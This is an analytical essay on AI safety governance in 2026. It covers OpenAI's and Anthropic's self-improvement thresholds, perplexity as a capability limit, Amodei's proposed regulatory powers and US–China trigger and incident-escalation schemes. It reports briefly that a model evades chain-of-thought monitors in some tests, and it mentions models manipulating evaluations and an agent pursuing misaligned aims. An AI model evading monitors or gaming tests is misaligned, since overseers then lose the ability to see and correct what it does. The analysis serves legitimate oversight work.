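Insiders make the decisions at all three companies. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff advises the leadership, which decides, and the board can overrule the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees oversee the company's public mission, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being risky too. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when the public version of a risk report on a highly capable model omits important information. The reviewer sees almost everything and can publish its disagreements,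 but cannot block a decision.

### OpenAI's self-improvement category

A model reaches High in this category when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released at that level, while the related GPT-6.2 Sol fell short of it. At High, the framework specifically requires security against theft, which helps keep the capability from others but does little about what the model does inside OpenAI.

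OpenAI did more than that for GPT-6.2 Astra, adding stronger monitoring and alignment checks. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi credits the company for admitting the rating but doubts that the extra steps would be enough if it mattered most. He cites OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Monitoring is one of the main protections for internal use, so this evasion weakens the extra steps at the level where OpenAI needs them.

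OpenAI defines Critical as fully automated AI research, which either of two indicators can show. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), with that pace sustained for several months.

The main published criticism, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the red line triggers too late. If "several months" means six, a developer working at five times the normal pace would make 30 months of progress in that time. If the developer took two months to reach that pace, averaging three times the normal pace, that would add another six months of progress. The total is three years of progress, which matches the critic's estimate. The critic considers this generous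 to OpenAI because it assumes that the acceleration stops at exactly five times the normal pace.

An example in Anthropic's policy shows how much progress that could be. If a developer's compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, its effective compute grows ninefold. If the pace doubles, two years' progress happens in one, and effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. On the same assumptions, three years' progress multiplies effective compute by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. If a new generation arrived every four weeks, a six-month wait would also allow six or seven generations before the rule required a halt.

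The three-year figure depends on how one reads "several months". Three months at a fivefold pace would give 15 months of progress, plus the progress made while accelerating to that pace. On any reading, though, the lagging indicator misses a pace below fivefold, however long it lasts. A developer that sustained four times the 2024 pace for a year would make four years' progress without meeting the indicator.

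OpenAI's fivefold threshold can reasonably be defended. The critic contrasts it with Anthropic's twofold threshold, but at twofold Anthropic has to take on projects and reports, and to delay only in the two situations described in its appendix, whereas OpenAI has to halt at fivefold. A halt level should be higher than a warning level, and the evidence from Anthropic fits that. METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the twofold line and still agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The three-year delay also arises only if the leading indicator fails to trigger first, since either indicator is enough.

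The value of that last point depends on the leading indicator, for which OpenAI gives no benchmark or method. The critic adds that the indicator would apply only once a model already did AI research better than the best humans, by which time the acceleration would be well under way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists evaluations for Critical biological and cyber capabilities, but for self-improvement only evaluations for High and some "additional informational assessments". Readers therefore cannot tell how close the model came to Critical, or what result would have put it there.

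The critic also argues that nobody can measure the lagging indicator, because OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or said how to judge whether two improvements are equivalent. The critic calls the trend in the efficiency of pretraining algorithms the best-measured one, but the research group Epoch AI puts it at between 4.5 and 14.3 months, a threefold range. The critic suggests that such estimates might be too uncertain to reveal a fivefold acceleration.

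METR's work at Anthropic makes this look too pessimistic. If an estimate of a fivefold speedup had the same proportional error as METR's estimate, it would range from about 3.9 to 7.4. Researchers with internal data could therefore distinguish fivefold from twofold, but not fourfold from sixfold. Time is the greater difficulty, because METR's study took eleven weeks, and at a fivefold pace that is more than a year of ordinary progress.

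Limited outside access is a further obstacle. Self-improvement is the category where the measurement is most disputed, but the critic found that it was the only one of the three with no outside evaluators in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. For biology, OpenAI had used the nonprofit SecureBio and the US government's AI testing centre. For cybersecurity, it had used that centre, its British counterpart and the security company Irregular.

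The critic proposes instead to halt when an independent body rules that a model's 50% time horizon has passed two months. That is roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading AI conference would accept. The critic concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary and mainly wants a concrete commitment made in advance. At the doubling time of about three and a half months assumed in the critique, this threshold would have left roughly two years to prepare. The proposal removes the ambiguity about generations and doesn't require months of acceleration to show up in the record first. But it would require tests with tasks that take skilled people months, and testers are already short of tasks long enough for current models. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed an industry-wide limit based on monitoring, which needs no measure of speed.

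## What stepwise limits did OpenAI and Anthropic propose in late 2026?

On 30 November 2026, a few hours apart, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits for all frontier developers, unlike a company's own safety framework, which binds only that company. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show, before passing each one, that their safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants Congress to let a government agency block models that pass a threshold without matching safeguards.

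### OpenAI's two principles

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system, which reliably does what people intend, could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as developers grow more confident in their safety methods and as human abilities improve. Under their other principle, a developer may pass each successive capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

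Under a stepwise limit, better safeguards can always get a developer past the next step. A limit on how smart AI becomes relative to people could still hold when every safeguard works. Altman expects the stepwise limit to matter sooner. In a post on X, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints, he wrote that monitoring and alignment will constrain progress in the immediate term, and that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. He described the plan as a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot".

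To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can monitor its model well enough to tell reliably what the model is doing and why. Developers now do this largely by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works on a problem. Brockman expects this to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Monitoring is a sensible first test because it gets weaker as models get stronger, so a developer cannot assume that what worked for the last model will work for the next.

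### How perplexity works

Altman and Brockman would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which they call "our closest approximation of model IQ". Jakub Pachocki argued for this measure on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester records the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

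Suppose that two models read a short line of computer code, `return total / count`, as four tokens:

| Token that came next | Weaker model's probability | Stronger model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| return | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| total | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| / | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| count | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| **Log-perplexity** | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| **Perplexity** | 2.7 | 2.0 |

To find the log-perplexity, the tester takes the natural logarithm of each probability, drops the minus sign and averages the results. For the stronger model this is (0.22 + 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.47) / 4 = 0.69. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 2.0, so on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. A real test works the same way on much more text.

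Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, though he had hesitated because they show competitors where the company stands. The table lists the scores he discusses, with perplexity calculated assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
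| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Transformative skills in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative capabilities, of unknown kind |

The weaker model in the worked example therefore scores about the same as GPT-3.5, and the stronger one falls in the range that OpenAI has not yet explored.

Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. By the time anyone first uses a model in the next range, he also wants developers to have agreed on how to evaluate such models and how to attack their safety cases.

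A perplexity limit has several advantages over the thresholds in company frameworks. Under a framework, someone has to name a danger, such as help with a biological weapon, and devise a test for it. A perplexity limit can rule out going further before anyone knows what the next danger is. It also works however much of the research AI has done. Pachocki thinks that AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring would probably not keep up. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement would require someone to establish how fast progress had become, while a perplexity limit would apply once the model's perplexity fell low enough, whatever the speed. Developers can also compute perplexity during pretraining, before further training turns the model into a capable agent.

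However, the score cannot be used to predict what models will be able to do past a given value. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance that mathematical breakthroughs would come at 0.76. Setting a limit at 0.70 would mean choosing to stop at the edge of what developers have seen, without having found that a model at 0.69 is dangerous.

### Four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes

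Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare because developers use different test texts, train on different mixtures of data, and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose another company's model split the line of code above into five tokens rather than four, but gave the whole line the same probability as the stronger model did, 1 in 16. Its log-perplexity would be 2.77 divided by five, or 0.55, compared with 0.69 for the stronger model, although it had predicted the text no better. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has suggested counting per byte of text instead. The line is 20 bytes long, so both models would score 0.2 bits per byte.

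OpenAI measured its published scores on its own internal code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, notes that outsiders cannot verify them. A test made of code could also understate a model's abilities. Developers normally want the lowest perplexity they can get, but a limit would give them a reason to look worse, and a model trained on little code would do badly on such a test even if it was strong elsewhere. Pachocki himself says that code is a poor guide to how capable GPT-2 and GPT-3 were, because of what they had trained on.

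Perplexity also misses progress made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity at all. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's own chart. Almost three years separate those models, and nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reasoning and other later training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated them as almost the same model. Other evaluations would have to catch this kind of progress. Both OpenAI documents call for using other evaluations alongside perplexity, but neither names one.

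Pachocki also concedes that a perplexity score does not correspond to any task that people care about, and Google DeepMind researchers have made a similar point, that a low score does not prove a model accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. His last concession is that the lowest score a model could reach is unknown, since nobody can predict text perfectly. As models approach that minimum, he expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals of perplexity would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability, with the largest at the last steps, where a mistake would do the most harm.

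The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a more basic doubt, that the shape of OpenAI's chart may be an artefact of how the company took its measurements. Zvi thinks this unlikely but possible, and OpenAI admits that the amount of test text is small.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. OpenAI's leaders likewise say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. Neither company gives a condition that would let an outsider tell when it was time to stop.

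Amodei's alternative, which he describes as an early outline, is a law with five elements. The first is **risk assessment**. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that companies would have to assess a new frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a Hot Air column hostile to the plan, summarizes it as requiring the assessment before either step. If so, the law would be stricter than Anthropic's own policy, which lets staff use a model before the company publishes its analysis.

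Testing and auditing would be mandatory. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a model's release, or its internal training or use, if the model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones.

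**Embedded evaluators** would work inside every frontier company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. According to Hot Air, they could come from the government or from government-licensed private organisations, on the model of bank supervision. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit such evaluators, but Zvi observes that the companies give less access than they promised because they want to protect their intellectual property.

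A **speed limit** on recursive self-improvement would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

The last element, **pacing**, comes closest to a stepwise limit. An agency would set capability thresholds, along with safety and security requirements for models that reach them. It could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a threshold without meeting the requirements.

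### The power to block training

The government could block a model under either pacing or testing, but the agency would have to establish different things. To block a model after testing, it would have to conclude that the model posed an unacceptable risk. A developer could dispute that, and could usually point out that earlier models had caused no catastrophe. Under pacing, the agency would only have to show that the model was above the threshold and that the protections were below the standard. Hot Air's summary makes the same distinction, noting that the power would cover more than models that present an imminent risk.

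Suppose the agency required any model capable of a month of skilled work to have security that could resist a hostile state's hackers. A developer whose model reached that level with weaker security would have to stop, whether or not anyone had tried to steal the weights. Most of the argument about how dangerous such models are would happen earlier, when the agency set the rule. A block would then be easier to use, because nobody would have to win that argument while a billion-dollar training run waited. But the rule would also give the agency a great deal of power over an industry on the basis of forecasts.

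The other four elements would give the agency much of what it would need to use this power. A risk assessment at the start of training gives notice that a strong model is coming. Evaluators inside the company can check whether its security matches its reports, and mandatory tests measure the model's capabilities. The waiting period gives people time to study a new model before it is used to help build the next one. Without such information, a regulator would often learn that a model had crossed a threshold only when the developer announced it.

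In its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asked for a government power to "block or deter the deployment" of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. By November, Amodei wanted that power to cover training and internal use as well, where Anthropic's own research had sped up.

### Who would set the thresholds

Amodei would give the task to an agency, which Hot Air reports he names as CAISSI, the AI safety body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also reports that he prefers blocking models to capping developers' computing power. The column is hostile to the plan, so its paraphrase calls for some caution, though there is no obvious reason to invent the agency's name. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describe the same power but mention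 only authorities or regulators. None of the three gives a value for any threshold.

OpenAI's leaders want developers to agree on the thresholds among themselves. They say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they do not say who would speak for society or how it would decide. Pachocki had earlier gone further on enforcement. According to AInauten's summary of his September essay, *An Alien Mind*, he wanted commitments such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to become requirements enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

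The two designs compare as follows.

| | OpenAI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Perplexity alongside other evaluations | Capability levels chosen by an agency |
| Enforcer | None named | A qualified agency (CAISSI, according to Hot Air) |
| Legal force | A shared industry standard | Federal law, which states could exceed |
| Remedy | Developers hold back at the limit | The agency blocks training, internal use or release |
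| Exit | Demonstrate sufficient safeguards, with monitoring as the first test | Meet the safety and security requirements for that capability |
| Left open | Value of the first limit, the milestone for passing it, who verifies it | Value of the thresholds, what evidence meets the requirements |

Under both plans, a halt ends when someone decides that safeguards are sufficient. Company frameworks already include that decision, and the main change in Amodei's plan is that the developer would no longer make it. OpenAI's leaders concede that applying their standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment" but do not say whose. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a similar complaint from Reuters, that Pachocki's essay did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. On the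 evidence so far, OpenAI has a candidate indicator but no enforcer, while Amodei's plan has an enforcer and still needs an indicator.

The two proposals could be combined by having an agency use perplexity as one of its measures. But Anthropic has said that it prefers capability evaluations and, according to Zvi, has not named a specific one. Capability tests detect gains from reasoning that perplexity misses, while perplexity is harder for a model to fake by behaving differently during a test. An agency could apply a limit when either measure reached its threshold, though this would cause more false alarms.

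### Reactions to perplexity as a trigger

Researchers mostly welcomed OpenAI's figures, with reservations about using them for limits. METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and to set limits around. A METR colleague who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, was not sure perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone. He argued that a cap on computing power would miss gains from using it more efficiently, which appear to account for a large part of the recent acceleration.

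Microsoft has made the most concrete response. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI. This is a small success for a shared measure, though it depended on OpenAI sharing its test. Suleyman cautions that the industry will need other test texts and a measure that works across different ways of dividing text into tokens.

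Anthropic has not published an equivalent figure. Nathan Calvin suspects that there is one in the redacted part of METR's report on the company, and has asked Anthropic to release it. Zvi also wants Anthropic to publish, but thinks that securities law may prevent it for now, because the company is in a quiet period until 14 December following its stock-market listing. He also points out that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

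### Reactions to the blocking power

Zvi agrees with Amodei that a federal law should not stop states from going further or replace companies' liability for harm, but he worries about whether the rules would have "teeth". A company could probably satisfy a reporting rule by writing an acceptable report without changing its conduct, and he sees a precedent in Anthropic's separate compliance document for California's law. The pacing power partly addresses this objection, since an agency that can stop a training run does not depend on a company's good faith. It addresses less of the objection if the agency has to rely on the company's report to know that a threshold has been crossed.

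Other critics think the regulator would have too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, calls it the plan's single point of failure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the leading companies to shape rules that only they can afford to follow. His complaint about officials has some force because pacing would let them act without showing that a model was dangerous. Amodei's administrative process would limit arbitrary decisions but also give companies ways to delay a block.

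Hot Air also accuses Anthropic of self-interest, arguing that the outside evaluators belong to a network funded by Anthropic and its associates, so the company would end up auditing its rivals. The column's evidence is mostly personal connections, but few people outside frontier companies do have the expertise to evaluate those companies, and any agency would face that shortage. Amodei's plan permits government evaluators, but they would reduce the conflict of interest only if the government could hire enough qualified people.

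The column also reprints a complaint about how many companies the rules would reach. According to the complaint, draft legislation Anthropic has circulated in Congress counts a model as frontier if training it took 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations, while today's leading models take about 10^27. That threshold alone would cover many smaller developers. However, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework Anthropic published in June covered only developers that also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Whether the complaint is fair depends on whether the draft legislation keeps that condition.

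Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts do not think Anthropic's plan would stop the most dangerous advances, although the article also calls the plan more detailed and explicit than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. Representative Greg Casar of Texas and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Both companies' plans are designed to let development resume if safeguards improve, but the bill has no such exit condition.

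### Prospects for a law

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said that they will make AI a top priority. Stanton quotes two academics who disagree about what will follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes, so a law would need enough votes to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate. For now, Amodei's stepwise limits have no legal force, and OpenAI's depend on rivals agreeing to a limit for which nobody has proposed a value.

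A federal law would also not cover Chinese developers. Hot Air points to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which in November ranked 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index of model quality. Amodei would address this by combining domestic rules with tighter export controls. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists a ban on shipping chips and chip-making equipment to China, an end to Chinese remote access to data centres, and measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He argues that the resulting lead would give American companies time to be careful. But he estimates that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A block on American development that lasted longer than that would use up the lead unless China stopped as well.

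## How could states share a graduated trigger?

A halt in one country is hard to sustain while a rival carries on. Shlomit Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, Washington may lose its advantage in what could be the most consequential technology of the century. Wagman adds that if Beijing restrains its developers but suspects that American ones are continuing in secret, it has every reason to abandon the deal. A trigger shared between states therefore needs two things that a company's own trigger does not, which are a way for each government to find out when a developer in the other country reaches a rung, and rules known to both in advance about how it may respond.

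Experts have supported the general idea without specifying these parts. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a report by the nonprofit The Future Society on a December 2025 meeting of 76 experts in London, includes a proposal for "capability-based stop-gaps". Reaching a capability milestone would automatically tighten restrictions and could justify slowing or stopping development. The participants did not define the milestones, and they thought no universal limit on self-improvement could work without coordination between the United States and China.

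### AI breakout time

Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. A proposal published online before the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping applies this margin, known as breakout time, to AI. It defines AI breakout time as how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the strongest models a treaty permits to a forbidden capability, either fully autonomous self-improvement or the ability to carry out biological attacks on people.

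The ceiling on permitted models would be well below the forbidden level, because developers with a strong model reach the next one sooner. A model close to the forbidden level might be harmless in itself but still let a cheater reach that level before anyone noticed. Uranium is different, because having half the amount needed for a bomb does not help a country enrich the rest any faster.

The proposal calls for a margin of at least two to three years, so that governments would probably still have one year to react even if the estimate were badly wrong. Its author believed that full self-improvement was only one or two years away. If that were right, the treaty would have to begin by destroying the weights of some existing models, probably including GPT-6.

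An authority overseeing the pause would watch for anything that could shrink the margin. Its best chance of detecting a secret project would be to track chips, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and it makes only about 60 a year. But governments monitor the large stock of existing chips poorly. If the margin shrank, the authority could order developers to destroy model weights, or reduce the number of chips that any one organisation may hold. The proposal also allows for military action against rogue data centres, but does not specify who could order it or when. It sets no condition for raising the ceiling, so it does not establish how the pause would end.

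The proposal attributes the breakdown of the Iran deal to politics, not to its one-year margin. That is a fair defence of the design, but an AI margin would need more frequent adjustment than Iran's, and each adjustment would face the same political pressures.

### When twelve months become six

Suppose the United States and China agree to keep the margin at twelve months or more. The forbidden level is eight times the permitted ceiling on a scale such as the time horizon, so a secret project starting from the ceiling needs three doublings to reach it. At four months per doubling, that takes twelve months. Someone then leaks a training method that cuts the doubling time to two months. The margin is now six months, although nobody has trained a stronger model.

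The authority can restore it by lowering the ceiling, cutting chips, or both. Lowering the ceiling below the best open-weight models would not help, because anyone could start from those. According to the proposal, they are six to eight months behind the leading closed models, or 1.5 to 2 doublings at the old pace. The table also makes the simplifying assumption that halving a project's chips halves its speed.

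| Situation | Doublings to the forbidden level | Months per doubling | Margin in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| After the leak | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Destroy all models stronger than the best open-weight ones | 4.5–5 | 2 | 9–10 |
| Halve the chips each organisation may hold | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Destroy those models and cut chips by 17–25% | 4.5–5 | 2.4–2.7 | 12 |

Destroying models is therefore not enough in this example. Cutting chips could be, but only if the authority knows where the chips are.

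Either government could dispute the estimate. If an estimate of the secret project's pace had the same proportional error as METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic, an estimated margin of six months could mean a true margin of about four to seven and a half. Even the upper figure is far below twelve, so this uncertainty would not excuse inaction. But if the estimate fell from twelve months to ten, the true margin could be anywhere from about seven months to almost thirteen, and a government that wanted to continue could plausibly claim that nothing had changed. A treaty with a few widely spaced steps would cause fewer such arguments than one with a step for every month. The distance to the forbidden level would be harder to agree on, since nobody has tested a model that has reached it.

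The governments could also disagree about who should bear the burden. The leading American companies keep their best weights private, so an order to destroy weights would fall mainly on them. Washington might argue that the country where the leak happened should bear the burden instead. Beijing could object that equal cuts in chips would hurt its developers more because American export controls already restrict their supply. Neither side could be sure that the other had destroyed every copy of the weights.

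A study as long as METR's at Anthropic, which cooperated, would use up about two-fifths of the six-month margin, so the treaty would have to state whether work stops while the two sides argue.

### Wagman's warning signs and brakes

Wagman proposes that governments agree only on when to slow or stop AI development, not on how fast it should advance. She doubts that the United States and China will soon agree about censorship, surveillance or military use, but argues that neither would benefit from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or enable a catastrophic biological attack.

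Her early-warning indicators include a rapid rise in the AI research that AI does on its own, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber skills. She also lists development methods that make it harder to see what AI systems are doing, and unusual increases in computing power. If the indicators show that safeguards are falling behind, developers must slow or pause the kinds of work named in the agreement while the dangerous capability is still out of reach.

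This trigger compares how fast capabilities and safeguards are improving, so the governments do not have to agree on how many months remain, but they must still agree on how good each other's safeguards are, which may be no easier. A government that wants its companies to continue can claim that their safeguards are improving quickly. It could use the same claim to leave a pause, since Wagman's brake would naturally be released once safeguards catch up.

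Most of Wagman's indicators are visible only inside a company. A large increase in computing power may show up in chip purchases or electricity use, but an attempt to manipulate a test will not. Wagman thinks the embedded evaluators Amodei has proposed could help with verification, but she points out that they solve the problem inside the laboratory and not between rivals. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying becomes the rational choice.

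Wagman, a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force (the international body against money laundering), argues that states can cooperate without trust, but cooperation does require a penalty that the other side fears. The obvious penalty for AI is losing access to chips, but Washington already restricts China's access for other reasons, so it has less left to take away.

### Escalate, alert or discard

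Governments might find it easier to agree on how to respond to something that has already happened. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, offer a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. It asks eight questions in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident? If not, discard it.
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they often do military uses? If so, discard it.
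3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights get out, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. Has it caused recognised harm, and does the harm reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to coordinate? Severe harm that also meets this test leads to escalation.
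7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries? If so, issue an alert.

Escalation calls for international coordination, and an alert calls for sharing information or offering help. A discarded incident needs no international response.

Gomez and colleagues applied the questions to ten incidents and variations on them. Five led to escalation, including a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign that used AI. Two led to alerts, one of them about an autonomous agent that had pursued misaligned aims. They discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Because the designers sorted the incidents themselves, the exercise is better evidence of where the questions fail than of how governments would answer them.

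Unlike many existing laws, Question 3 does not require harm to have occurred. Under California's Senate Bill 53, an escape of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may detect a theft but has no way of seeing what the thief does with the weights. Developers cannot detect some incidents at all. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) notes that intelligence agencies and journalists uncovered some state influence campaigns that had left no signal in any developer's systems. An incident channel that carried only company reports would miss such campaigns.

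The procedure works poorly for continuous harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on a small share of a very large number of users. These harms always cross borders, so governments would have to respond either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal rate of harm and escalating when the rate changes abnormally. The experts in London raised a similar problem with self-improvement. They said it has already begun, so any limit looks arbitrary. A trigger based on an abnormal change in the pace of self-improvement would avoid part of that objection.

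Escalation gives other governments a reason to coordinate but does not require a developer to stop training. The framework's four questions for judging whether harm is irreversible are whether people can contain it, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. Governments could use the same questions to decide when an escalation is over.

### China's emergency grades

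China already has a graded system for emergencies. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. Warnings of natural disasters, accidents and epidemics have four levels, rising from blue through yellow and orange to red. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

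In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) match company safety frameworks to the first two phases. Setting capability thresholds and planning safeguards for each one counts as preparedness, and regularly testing models against the thresholds counts as monitoring. For the response phase, they suggest suspending or restricting public and internal access to critically dangerous models. For recovery, they suggest blameless investigations and revised safety policies, but do not require either before a model returns to service.

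China's grades only partly match company thresholds because the grades measure how serious an event is, while the thresholds measure what a model could do before any event. The top grade might still help negotiators, because China and the United States could agree more easily on what to prevent than on when to halt development. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they say is consistent with both the worst tier in China's natural-disaster plan and California's definition of catastrophic risk.

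A Chinese company would report to its own regulators, so the US government would learn of an incident only if the Chinese government told it. Chinese companies must register public-facing models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues want approval to depend on having a safety framework and passing tests for dangerous capabilities. But as in several company frameworks, a check before public release would come too late to govern internal use.

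### Where the talks stand

In early December 2026, neither the US–China talks nor Britain's plan for the G20 group of large economies included a graduated trigger. The closest thing to a step in one was the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September to create, along with a dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

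The channel is for telling the other government that something serious has gone wrong, but it sets no threshold or remedy. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that officials still had to settle the details when the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The three conditions in Gomez and colleagues' third question would make a sensible first list of what to report, since none requires either side to wait for casualties.

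At Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule covers one use of AI and applies however capable the models become. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington had tightened its chip restrictions days earlier and that China was threatening countermeasures. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

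Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. People must be able to "tell when it is going wrong and step in", but no guardrail specifies a capability that would require them to step in. The compact could still adopt thresholds through the international standards that the AI Security Institute promised to publish for discussion before the G20 summit in Miami.

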